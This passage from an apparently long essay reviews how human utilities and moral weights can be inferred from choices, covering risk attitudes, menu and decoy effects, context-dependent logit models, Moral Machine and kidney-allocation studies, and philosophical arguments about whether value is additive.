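If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of improving on the worst outcome counts for only a quarter of the improvement, and a gamble's value is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. This version also permits the Allais choices for any k between about 1.2 and 3. If the utility of money is its square root, k is 2.24, so both choices follow.

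For gains, r has the same role as w in the 1992 version of prospect theory. The two theories can use the same curve to fit the same choices equally well, and differ only in whether the curve represents a misperception or an aim. More choices between gambles cannot show which interpretation is right, so the riskless comparisons and the revision experiments matter.

The main argument against Buchak concerns choices made as information arrives in stages. Suppose a person prefers A to B and D to C, and then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. Choosing between A and B is now the same as choosing between C and D, so she must abandon one of her earlier preferences. Buchak's defenders reply that the person can judge a plan as a whole and stick to it. A defender of expected utility could redescribe the outcomes, as Broome does for menus, so that getting nothing is worse after turning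 down a certain million than after taking a gamble with a small chance of winning. This makes her preferences consistent with expected utility but, as with menus, adds utilities to estimate.

### Correct the curve or keep it

If the distortion is an error, a learner should correct for it, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker did with health utilities. For the woman who switched from $400 to the gamble at a 50% chance of $1,000, the corrected value of $400 is 0.42, so a system acting for her would take the gamble whenever the chance exceeded 42%. Between 42% and 50%, it would gamble when she would not, because it would assume she was misjudging the odds.

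If the curve expresses what she cares about, the system should keep it and gamble only when the chance of winning is above 50%. Her utilities are 0.42 and 1 either way. But if the system keeps the curve, it has to compare how good each outcome is with the others the option might produce. So even if her utility is additive, the system cannot calculate one outcome variable's contribution from that variable's probabilities alone.

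The system also has to know which decisions to evaluate together. Suppose a person values each dollar equally, has r(p) = p², and can toss a coin to win $200 or lose $100. The toss is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to her, so she should refuse it. A hundred such tosses have less than one chance in a thousand of losing money overall, and together they are worth about $4,150 to her. A system that evaluated each toss separately would turn down all hundred. Whether she would want that depends on whether her caution applies to each choice, to a month's choices or to her whole life, and the system cannot learn this from her answers about single gambles.

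## Choices from menus of several options

Peterson and colleagues found that the value people put on a gamble seemed to depend on what they were comparing it with. Menus of three or more options test menu-independence more directly, because researchers can check whether adding an option changes how people choose between the original two.

### Red buses and blue buses

For a menu of several options, the logit rule is:

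P(i) = e^(βu_i) / (the sum of e^(βu_j) over every option j on the menu)

If we divide the probability of one option by that of another, the sums cancel:

P(i) / P(j) = e^(β[u_i − u_j])

This ratio doesn't depend on any other option, so if people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only two options, they must still do so when the menu also contains C and D. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that a rule that makes choice probability proportional to utility also has this property.

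IIA can give wrong predictions when two options are nearly identical. In a standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. IIA requires the car and the red bus to keep equal shares, and the two buses are equally good, so each option would get a third of commuters and a third of drivers would switch to a bus. We would instead expect half of commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

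An analyst who applied the logit rule to that 50/25/25 split would conclude that the car's utility is ln(2)/β higher than the red bus's, although choices from the original menu implied that the two were equal. Under the proportional rule, the car would have twice the red bus's utility.

The example doesn't require anyone's values to depend on the menu. If half of commuters strongly prefer cars and the other half strongly prefer buses of any colour, each person can satisfy IIA even though the town as a whole does not. A mixed logit represents this by giving each group its own utilities. It cannot explain every menu effect, however, because adding an option to a mixed logit never raises an existing option's share. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this condition regularity.

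### Decoys

Researchers have described three main ways in which an extra option changes the choice between the others:

- Attraction effect: adding a decoy that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes more people choose B.
- Compromise effect: an option becomes more popular when additions to the menu put it in the middle, as when a very expensive wine makes the medium-priced one look reasonable.
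- Similarity effect: a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as the blue bus does.

A near-copy of B can therefore help or hurt B, depending on whether it is plainly worse or about as good.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested decoys with two sets of gambles. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. In the other, they chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. The shares choosing the riskier of the two original gambles were:

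| Riskier gamble | How the odds appeared | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |

When the odds were given as numbers, adding the decoy doubled or nearly doubled the target option's share. This violates regularity, so a mixture of people with fixed utilities cannot explain it. When the odds were shown on a wheel, the effect almost disappeared. Yet few people chose the decoy in either format, so most could presumably see that it was worse.

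Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as fruit, drinks and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no attraction effect in any of them. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%. They failed to replicate five published studies that had reported the effect with realistic products. In a few of the 19 studies, 10% or more of participants chose the decoy. Those studies are weaker tests than the wheels because some people did not find the decoy inferior.

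Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found the effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied a lot between people. Decoys are therefore a serious concern for surveys that describe options with numbers, but much less of a concern when people can see or taste the options.

### Mistaking a decoy for a change in values

The $33 gambles show how a decoy can distort a utility weight. Suppose an analyst assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $33, and uses the logit rule with a sensitivity of 10. Without the decoy, 21% choose the riskier gamble, so its log-odds are ln(0.21/0.79) = −1.32. Dividing by the sensitivity gives a utility difference of 0.13 in favor of the safer gamble. The riskier gamble has an expected utility of 0.28, so the safer one's is 0.41. Dividing that by the safer gamble's 73% chance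 of paying gives $12 a utility of 0.57.

With the decoy, 37% choose the riskier gamble. If we ignore the few who chose the decoy, the log-odds are −0.53 and the same calculation gives $12 a utility of 0.46. The analyst would report that the second group is less averse to risk, even though the researchers changed nothing except to add the decoy. A system using the first group's figure would choose $12 for certain over an even chance of $33, and a system using the second group's figure would choose the gamble.

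The decoy's own share also distorts the utility estimates. If 1% of people choose it and 37% choose the gamble it resembles, the log-odds between them are 3.6, which implies a difference in utility of 0.36. But the gamble on $33 has a utility of only 0.28, so the analyst would conclude that a 28% chance of winning $30 is worse than nothing. People easily reject an option that is slightly but obviously worse, and a logit rule with one fixed sensitivity treats their near-unanimous rejection as a large difference in value.

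### Letting the menu shift the weights

Tomlinson and Benson propose a repair, the linear context logit, which lets the average features of the menu change the weight on each feature. Let x_i be the list of option i's d features, x_C the average of those lists over menu C, θ the list of base weights, and A a table of d × d numbers. The utility of option i is then:

u_i = (θ + A x_C) · x_i

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding the results. These utilities go into the logit rule, with the sensitivity absorbed into the weights. The number in row p and column q of A is how much the weight on feature p changes when the menu's average for feature q rises by one. The table adds d² parameters to the original d. If they are all zero, the model reduces to the ordinary logit.

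In their example, a diner scores restaurants on price, speed and wine, with base weights of −1, 1 and 1. Each one-point rise in the menu's average price lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1. On a menu of two expensive restaurants with an average price of 1, the weights become −1, 0 and 2. Steak Deluxe scores 1, 0 and 1, and Château Caviar scores 1, −3 and 2. Steak Deluxe has the higher utility under the base weights (0 to −2), but Château Caviar does under the adjusted weights (3 to 1). The linear adjustment becomes less plausible on menus unlike those in the data. At an average price of 2, for example, the weight on speed would be −1, so the diner would prefer slow service.

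Utility is still linear in the unknown numbers, so a search for the best fit still finds it. But the data must include at least d + 1 menus whose average features differ in independent ways, and a model of cars with 21 features needs 441 extra parameters. An earlier model, from *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019), often needs more parameters because it lets each option directly raise or lower the utility of every other option. For 100 kinds of sushi it needs 9,900 parameters, compared with 42 for a linear context logit with six features, and the fitted model can't predict choices of a kind of sushi that is not in the data.

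Tomlinson and Benson tested their linear context logit on seven datasets of choices between options such as cars, hotels and sushi. It fitted four of them significantly better than the ordinary logit, but significantly improved predictions of new choices in only two. They scored predictions by how far down the model's ranking the chosen option came, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. The score improved from 0.294 to 0.266 for alternative-fuel cars, but only from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotel bookings. A mixed logit, with fixed weights for each of several groups, scored 0.320 on the bookings, although by likelihood it fitted them slightly worse than the linear context logit. Differences between people seem to have mattered more than shifts in the weights for predicting which hotel someone would book.

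Some of the improvement in fit may have nothing to do with menus. One of the four datasets, District-Smart, contains only pairs of voting districts, and participants said which had the more compact shape. Take two options with a single feature, whose values are x and y. If the weight is θ plus *a* times the menu's average, the difference in utility is:

[θ + a(x + y)/2] × (x − y) = (θx + ax²/2) − (θy + ay²/2)

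The right-hand side is the difference between two values of one fixed, curved utility function. The same is true with several features whenever feature q affects the weight on p exactly as much as p affects the weight on q, and the utility function then includes interactions between features. So when weights appear to shift with the menu in data on pairs, the reason may be that utility is not linear in the features.

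### Menus that reveal who is choosing

The largest effects in the data on alternative-fuel cars were that people liked trucks, vans and station wagons more when the menu contained more vehicles of the same type. Tomlinson and Benson traced this to the survey's design. Respondents saw vehicles similar to the one they planned to buy next, so a menu full of trucks usually meant that the respondent already wanted a truck.

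Tomlinson and colleagues give an example with pets. A quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of cat people see a menu of a cat and a dog, and the other quarter see a menu that also includes a fish. For dog people, these proportions are reversed. The two groups are equally common among those who see the shorter menu, so 50% of them choose a dog. Dog people make up 90% of those who see the longer menu, so 70% choose a dog. Adding the fish seems to make dogs more attractive, although it changes nobody's choice. If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5% would choose a dog, with or without the fish.

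Menus tailored to each person can provably produce any pattern of choices, even if every person has fixed utilities. A violation of regularity is therefore good evidence of menu-dependence in an experiment that assigns menus at random, but not in records from an online shop that recommends products to suit each customer.

One remedy is to include the chooser's characteristics in the model. Another is to give more weight to choices from menus that people like the chooser rarely see. Both need data on whatever links people's tastes to their menus. In two surveys of how San Franciscans travel, menu effects looked significant until Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for respondents' characteristics. In the hotel bookings, they remained significant after similar controls. Tailored menus can also bias ordinary weights. If a website already shows people hotels they like, many will pick the cheapest,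 and the analyst will overestimate how much they care about price.

The sushi data rule out this explanation because the menus were random. People who saw menus with oilier sushi were more averse to oily sushi, so the menu itself probably caused the difference. Even in these data, adding menu effects did not improve predictions of new choices.

### Stable values and noisy comparisons

The linear context logit gives a different set of weights for every menu, so a system that acts for someone has to decide which set to use. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping the person's weights the same across menus. In its model, menu effects arise because the person is unsure how good each option is.

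She has two sources of evidence. One is a rough impression of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus random noise. The other is a set of comparisons between options on each attribute, where one option is higher than another, lower or about the same. Each comparison has a small probability of coming out at random. She combines this evidence with what she knows about the options she usually meets, and chooses the option on the menu with the highest expected utility.

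This makes the attraction effect a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose the utilities of the options she usually encounters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she has no direct impression of B. Her best estimate of B's utility is then 1/2. If she learns that B is better than a randomly chosen option, her estimate rises to 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. A decoy provides this kind of evidence for B, because B beats it on every attribute. A beats the decoy on only some attributes, so the decoy provides little evidence for A.

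To infer the weights from a choice, an analyst has to account for every impression and comparison the person might have had. Doing this exactly would take far too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate the expected utilities and another to predict choices from the weights and noise levels. They also built a combined model in which the menu's averages can shift the weights, as in the linear context logit.

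They compared the models on four datasets. Two were District-Smart and the alternative-fuel cars. In the hotel study, participants chose among three hotels by price and rating, from menus designed to produce context effects. In the property study, they ranked three homes by how good a deal the rent was. The table shows each model's total error on choices it was not fitted to, measured by negative log-likelihood, so lower is better:

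| Dataset | Ordinary logit | Linear context logit | Noisy comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| District-Smart | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The linear context logit beat both new models on the cars, though its lead over the plain noisy-comparison model was not statistically significant. It also beat the plain model on District-Smart. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few menus of cars to train their networks. Those menus were tailored to the people choosing, which may also have helped the linear context logit, because it can use the number of trucks on a menu as a clue to who is choosing. The gains are small. On District-Smart, the best model gave the option people chose a typical probability of 54%, compared with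 53% for the ordinary logit and 50% for a guess.

The models differed much more in how well their weights matched people's rankings. Other participants in the District-Smart study had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. The weights from the noisy-comparison model put about 81% of pairs of districts in the same order as these rankings, compared with 64% for the linear context logit and 58% for the ordinary logit. So the noisy-comparison model recovered people's judgements better than the linear context logit did, even though it predicted choices less well.

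This result depended on penalties against relying too heavily on menu effects or errors of comparison to explain choices. Without the penalties, all three menu-sensitive models agreed with the rankings less than half the time, and the linear context logit did so only 32% of the time. The ordinary logit needed no such penalties. De Peuter and colleagues tuned the penalties on one of the six sets of rankings and then included that set in the test, which favours the penalised models. They explain the failures by saying that participants had different ideas of compactness and that the flexible models wrongly fitted these differences as menu effects.

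The stable-utility approach was also better with little data. In the property study, after only 25 answers per person, it predicted each person's remaining choices significantly better than the linear context logit. It assumes the common context effects, whereas the linear context logit has to estimate them from the answers.

### The last apple

Some menu effects are not mistakes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but, if the other apple were removed, would take nothing, because it is impolite to take the last one. Her choices violate Sen's α, a consistency condition under which anyone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when other options are removed.

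A linear context logit could fit her choices by making the weight on apples rise with the amount of fruit in the bowl, but this would misrepresent her reason for leaving the last apple. A model of noisy comparison would have to treat leaving it as an error, and a system that corrected the error would give her the apple.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies a broader class of preferences, in which the value of an outcome depends on what another option would have produced. For example, a doctor may think that killing a patient with an experimental drug is worse than letting him die on the standard treatment when the drug would have saved him.

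The main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or require cash bail. Suppose 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest under bail and 83% would if released. If a defendant's outcomes under bail and release are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of 12% who would have avoided it if released. A judge who gives preventing a rearrest half the weight of avoiding one caused by bail compares 7 with 12 and releases the defendant, even though release leads to more rearrests overall.

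Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had used the same numbers to argue against such utilities. In their version, a person chooses between two rounds of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance, and the deadlier round has the higher utility. Koch and colleagues reply that this utility function suits the judge's decision but not the gambler's, just as an ordinary utility function can suit one decision and not another.

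Another objection is that these preferences can form a cycle. Suppose someone cares only about getting more than the alternative would have paid. Option A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. If the draws are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Koch and colleagues answer by including in each outcome what the other options would have produced, so getting 4 when the alternative would have paid 1 is a different outcome from getting 4 when it would have paid 7. With outcomes described this way, expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the circle disappears because the three choices involve different outcomes. Broome treats the car buyer the same way, and Koch and colleagues prove that the approach works for a whole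 class of preferences.

The utilities are still hard to learn despite the proof. With five treatments, an ordinary utility function needs ten numbers, one for surviving and one for dying under each treatment. A counterfactual utility function needs 160, one for each treatment choice under each of the 32 possible combinations of outcomes across the five treatments. The probabilities are also a problem, because each patient receives only one treatment and no study can observe how often the same patient would survive under one treatment and die under another. Critics such as Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject the approach partly for this reason.

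Expected utility can be calculated from ordinary trial data only if the counterfactual utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms for what each treatment would do. Additivity reduces the 160 numbers to 30. But with only two treatments, an additive counterfactual utility always recommends the same treatment as some ordinary utility, so it can't represent the doctor's special concern about causing a death.

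The guest's choice is easier to model. A learner can add a single feature, "takes the last one", with a negative weight. Utility is then still a fixed weighted sum, and the new weight also applies to the last slice of cake or the last empty seat. This is much simpler than treating every combination of an item and a menu as a separate outcome, which could also be done but would produce 5,120 outcomes for ten items. The feature can be tested by telling the guest that there are more apples in the kitchen, in which case she should take the apple.

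But someone has to think of the feature first and decide that it belongs among her values. A feature such as "chosen alongside a worse gamble" would fit the decoy data equally well. The difference is that the attraction effect vanished when the same odds appeared on a wheel, whereas good manners should not depend on how the fruit is presented.

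## Moral weights from accident dilemmas and kidney allocation

The dinner guest cared about manners as well as apples, and one extra feature captured this. Moral dilemmas usually involve more considerations, and the choice of features is less obvious. The largest studies ask people to choose between two options with known outcomes, either which of two groups a car hits or which of two patients receives a kidney.

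### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. In each session, visitors click the outcome they prefer in 13 such dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas vary nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, and staying or swerving.

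The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster that includes many Asian countries. These preferences are averages over many different accidents, so a moderate preference for the young in every accident could produce the same average as a very strong preference in some accidents and none in others.

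To predict particular choices, researchers usually give each kind of character a weight, add up the weights of everyone an option spares, and apply the logit rule to the difference. If 80% of people spare a girl rather than a man when nothing else differs, her weight exceeds his by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, with the sensitivity set to 1. Because the weights add, they also determine the predictions for larger groups. If each man has a weight of 0.7, the predicted share of people who spare two men rather than one is 67%, and the predicted share who spare five rather than one is 94%.

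Because the outcomes are certain, the answers contain no information about attitudes to risk. A standard gamble measures the size of a utility by the risk a person would accept. Here, the size is inferred from how lopsided the answers are and how many of one character people would trade for another. A real car would face uncertain outcomes, such as a 30% chance of hitting a child against a 60% chance of hitting an adult. Its designers could apply the weights only by assuming that people value such lotteries by their expected utility, and the website's questions did not test that assumption.

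### One person's weights from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the 20 characters and the circumstances of the accident with 18 abstract features, such as being female, old, a doctor or a passenger. Utility is a weighted sum of these features, so being a doctor adds the same amount for a woman as for a man.

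They wanted weights for each respondent, but eight answers cannot determine 18 weights. Their hierarchical model therefore assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the norm for a group, such as a country. The model learns the norm, the spread and the correlations from everyone's answers, then uses them to estimate what one person's answers leave undetermined. Suppose the weights on infants and pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. If someone values infants one unit more than the norm, the model's best estimate is that she values pregnant women 0.8 units more than the norm.

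Kim and colleagues took 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, in samples of 4 to 128 people, and predicted the other five. Accuracy improved as the samples grew, and the model was more accurate than three simpler ones: a single set of weights on characters, a single set of weights on features, and separate weights for each person with no shared norm. They present the accuracies only as a graph. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) adapts the model to a virtual-reality driving experiment in Germany and reports an accuracy of 82%. That experiment had only six kinds of character, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model predicts Moral Machine answers.

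Sivill also doubts that moral weights follow a normal distribution, which allows for very few people far from the average, such as someone who would never swerve whatever the numbers. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) found that a neural network predicted better than the hierarchical model when the true distribution was not normal. But all its participants were simulated with additive utility, so the result is not evidence about whether people's utility is additive.

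### What the additive model missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested additivity on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its additive model had 22 parameters: a weight for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The paper compared this model with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters and could learn any interaction.

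Agrawal and colleagues used the network as a guide, looking for dilemmas where it disagreed with the additive model, because the additive model's largest errors in the raw data were often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. Both models predicted a figure in or near that range, so the odd result was no reason to change the additive model.

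*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes a dilemma in which a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of people spared the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the additive model predicted 41%, because its fixed penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in weight between a pregnant woman and a cat.

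The researchers added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals, and others for old against young, male against female and so on. They then added finer distinctions and combinations of two or three features, until the model predicted about as well as the network:

| Model | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Character weights and penalties (additive) | 75.6% |
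| Plus six types of comparison | 76.0% |
| Plus further types of comparison | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma, with those answers already known, would be right only 80.4% of the time. The additive model is therefore fairly close to the best possible, and including interactions improves its accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. But its errors are concentrated in recognisable kinds of dilemma. For example, a car using the additive weights would run over the pregnant woman to save the cat, although nearly four in five people would want it to do the opposite.

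The feature "humans against animals" describes the pair of options rather than either group, so adding it makes a person's weight depend on who is in the other group, which violates menu-independence. People may also answer more decisively when two groups differ in one obvious way, but if the weights stay the same, that would only strengthen the predicted preference, not reverse it.

Agrawal and colleagues checked three of the patterns in new experiments. The one about children tests additivity most directly. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two people with another adult added to each side. Under additive utility the extra adults should cancel out, and they did when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But participants penalized illegal crossing more when the child was with an adult than when the child was alone, perhaps because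 they don't blame children for breaking traffic rules. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none.

In another experiment, the car would hit either a human or a dog, and people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. This is weaker evidence of an interaction, because an additive model with a low weight on criminals would also predict it. In the third experiment, the crossing had no signal. When the car was heading for someone participants valued less, such as a large person rather than an athlete, they treated that person almost as if he were crossing illegally. They were less inclined to treat the athlete that way.

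### Choosing who gets a kidney

Kidney exchanges swap donors between patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked people which attributes should count in deciding who gets a kidney. They then created eight patient profiles by combining two levels each of age, drinking and other health problems, and asked a second group to choose between two profiles at a time. From these choices they estimated a score for each profile, with the chance of choosing a patient proportional to that patient's score. For example, people would choose a patient with a score of 1 over one with a score of 0.25 in 80% of comparisons. The logarithms of the scores are the utilities in the logit rule. Because each profile has its own score, the effect of one attribute can depend in any way on the other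 two.

Their algorithm still arranges as many transplants as possible and uses the scores only to choose between equally large sets of transplants. In simulations, the scores changed which patients got kidneys, but their exact values mattered little beyond the ranking of the profiles. This is reassuring, because choices between two patients don't determine how to combine scores for several patients. Suppose one set of transplants helps patients with scores of 1 and 0.1, and another helps two patients with scores of 0.5 each. The first set has the higher total, 1.1 against 1. If we add the logarithms of the scores instead, the second set has the higher total, although both scales fit the original choices equally well.

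In *On the stability of moral preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers are stable by asking the same participants the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often on cases that they found difficult and took longer to answer.

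We would expect this if people have stable values and make errors when two patients seem about equally deserving. Kim and colleagues found that American users of the Moral Machine took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which fits the same account. But people's values may also shift from day to day. If someone gives her less usual answer to each of five controversial questions 15% of the time, independently for each question, there is a 56% chance that a single survey records at least one such answer.

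*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about how they would decide which patient should get a kidney. Participants differed widely in how much importance they gave the same patient attributes. Some used thresholds and other shortcuts instead of steady trade-offs, some changed their minds about how much an attribute should count, and some lacked confidence in their decisions, partly because they wanted more information about the patients.

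These findings require different changes to a model. If someone counts a patient as old only above 70, a single yes-or-no feature captures this and utility stays additive. If she ignores age unless two patients differ by at least 20 years, the importance of age depends on who else needs the kidney. To account for changes of mind, researchers need to ask the same questions repeatedly. Doubt caused by missing information is harder to handle, because a logit model would treat it as a weak preference even though the person might have a strong one if she knew more.

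### Missing motives and varying weights

All of these models depend on having the right features. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) looked for them more systematically by comparing 526 utility functions for choices about money. One player chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Each of the four payoffs ranged from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. The candidate functions combined terms such as the chooser's own payoff, the stranger's payoff, and separate penalties for getting less or more than the stranger.

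The best function had seven parameters. Most people cared about the stranger's payoff, but about one-ninth as much as they cared about their own. They disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind, contrary to the assumption in earlier models. Their sensitivity to the stranger's payoff and to inequality grew more than proportionally with the amounts, so utility was not linear in money.

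Stanley and colleagues warn that when a utility function leaves out a motive, its other weights pick up that motive's effect. Suppose a generous person values each unit of her own payoff at 1 and each unit of a stranger's at 0.2. An analyst watches her divide fixed sums, always keeping at least half, and assumes that she cares only about her own payoff and about not being too far ahead. A penalty of 0.1 for each unit she is ahead explains all her choices, because every unit she gives away also narrows the gap by two. Now suppose she can give the stranger either 5 or 2, and gets 2 herself either way. She would choose to give 5, but the analyst's model assigns both options the same utility because she isn't ahead in either.

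Another approach is to let the weights vary. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households should get humanitarian aid first. The model mixes eight sets of weights on seven criteria according to the observed context of the person making the judgement. For example, the weights for someone from one region might be 70% one set and 30% another. Within a given context, utility is still mainly a weighted sum, plus a small correction from a neural network.

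Nowak has validated the model only on a synthetic population. A program generated 104 million answers from known weights, and the model passed all 16 tests, including putting the criteria in the right order. This shows that the method can recover weights that vary in the way the program assumed, but not that human weights vary that way, because Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers. Real data will also be much scarcer. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that neural models of choice need at least 50 observations per parameter. The correction alone has 2,353 parameters, so it would need about 118,000 answers, but the planned study will collect only several thousand in each part of its sample.

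### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often assess a moral factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin and another who finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, so it cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

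Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to arguments of this form. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) explains that Kagan thinks they covertly assume that value is additive. A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another, because its effect can depend on the other factors. The Moral Machine respondents seem to agree with him about jaywalking, which they gave less weight when the only jaywalker was a child. A researcher who measured the penalty for jaywalking on adults and then applied it to children would make the same kind of inference as Rachels.

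Two ideas in philosophy support Kagan. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that some things are "organic unities", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown's examples include tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, meaning that a consideration can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think it is blue.

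Moore thought that a part keeps its own value wherever it appears and that the whole has some extra value. Dancy thinks what the part contributes can change. In a utility model, Moore's view corresponds to constant weights plus an interaction term, and Dancy's to weights that vary with circumstances, so the two can often fit the same choices.

### Adding up only what ultimately matters

Brown discusses a view that philosophers attribute to Kant: it is better for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. No fixed weight on happiness can represent this, since it would have to be positive for one person and negative for the other. However, Graham Oddie pointed out that value becomes additive again if we replace happiness with getting what one deserves. With a weight of 4 on virtue and 2 on desert, the values that Brown uses as an illustration come out exactly:

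| Person | Value | From virtue | From desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, makes this a general defence of additivity. He likes cycling and music, but not listening to music while cycling, because then he can't focus on either. So he also cares about being able to focus. He thinks that whenever values seem not to add up, we should expect to find that we have left out something that ultimately matters. This view implies that the additive fallacy is a mistake about superficial factors such as jaywalking, and that ultimate factors, perhaps including responsibility, still add up.

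Schwarz's argument relies on separability, the condition that swapping one component for another always changes the total value in the same direction. Under some technical conditions, separability guarantees that an additive scale exists. A commenter on his post notes that one of these conditions could fail if the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, because the possible values would then form two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that the condition might fail but doubts this is a serious problem.

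Oddie's trick of replacing one factor with another does not always work. Suppose a situation has value 1 if someone is both virtuous and happy, and 0 otherwise. No two yes-or-no factors that can combine freely make these values additive. Additivity requires the outcome with both factors and the outcome with neither to have the same total value as the two outcomes with one factor each. But only one of the four outcomes has value 1, so one pair totals 1 and the other totals 0.

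Brown proves that additivity can still always be restored if any proposition can count as a part. For Kant's four outcomes, one solution gives a weight of −2 to "not both virtuous and happy", 0 to "not both virtuous and unhappy", 2 to "not both vicious and unhappy" and 4 to "not both vicious and happy". A virtuous and happy person satisfies the last three, for a total of 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other three outcomes also get the right values.

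Brown concludes that additivity is not a significant claim about the value of such propositions, because it doesn't rule out any view about complete outcomes, and only complete outcomes matter in practice. His proof is convincing, but an analyst also uses the parts to predict the value of outcomes that nobody has been asked about. Brown's weights can't do this, because there is one for every complete outcome and the analyst has to know the values of all the outcomes before calculating any of the weights.

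### When either reason is enough

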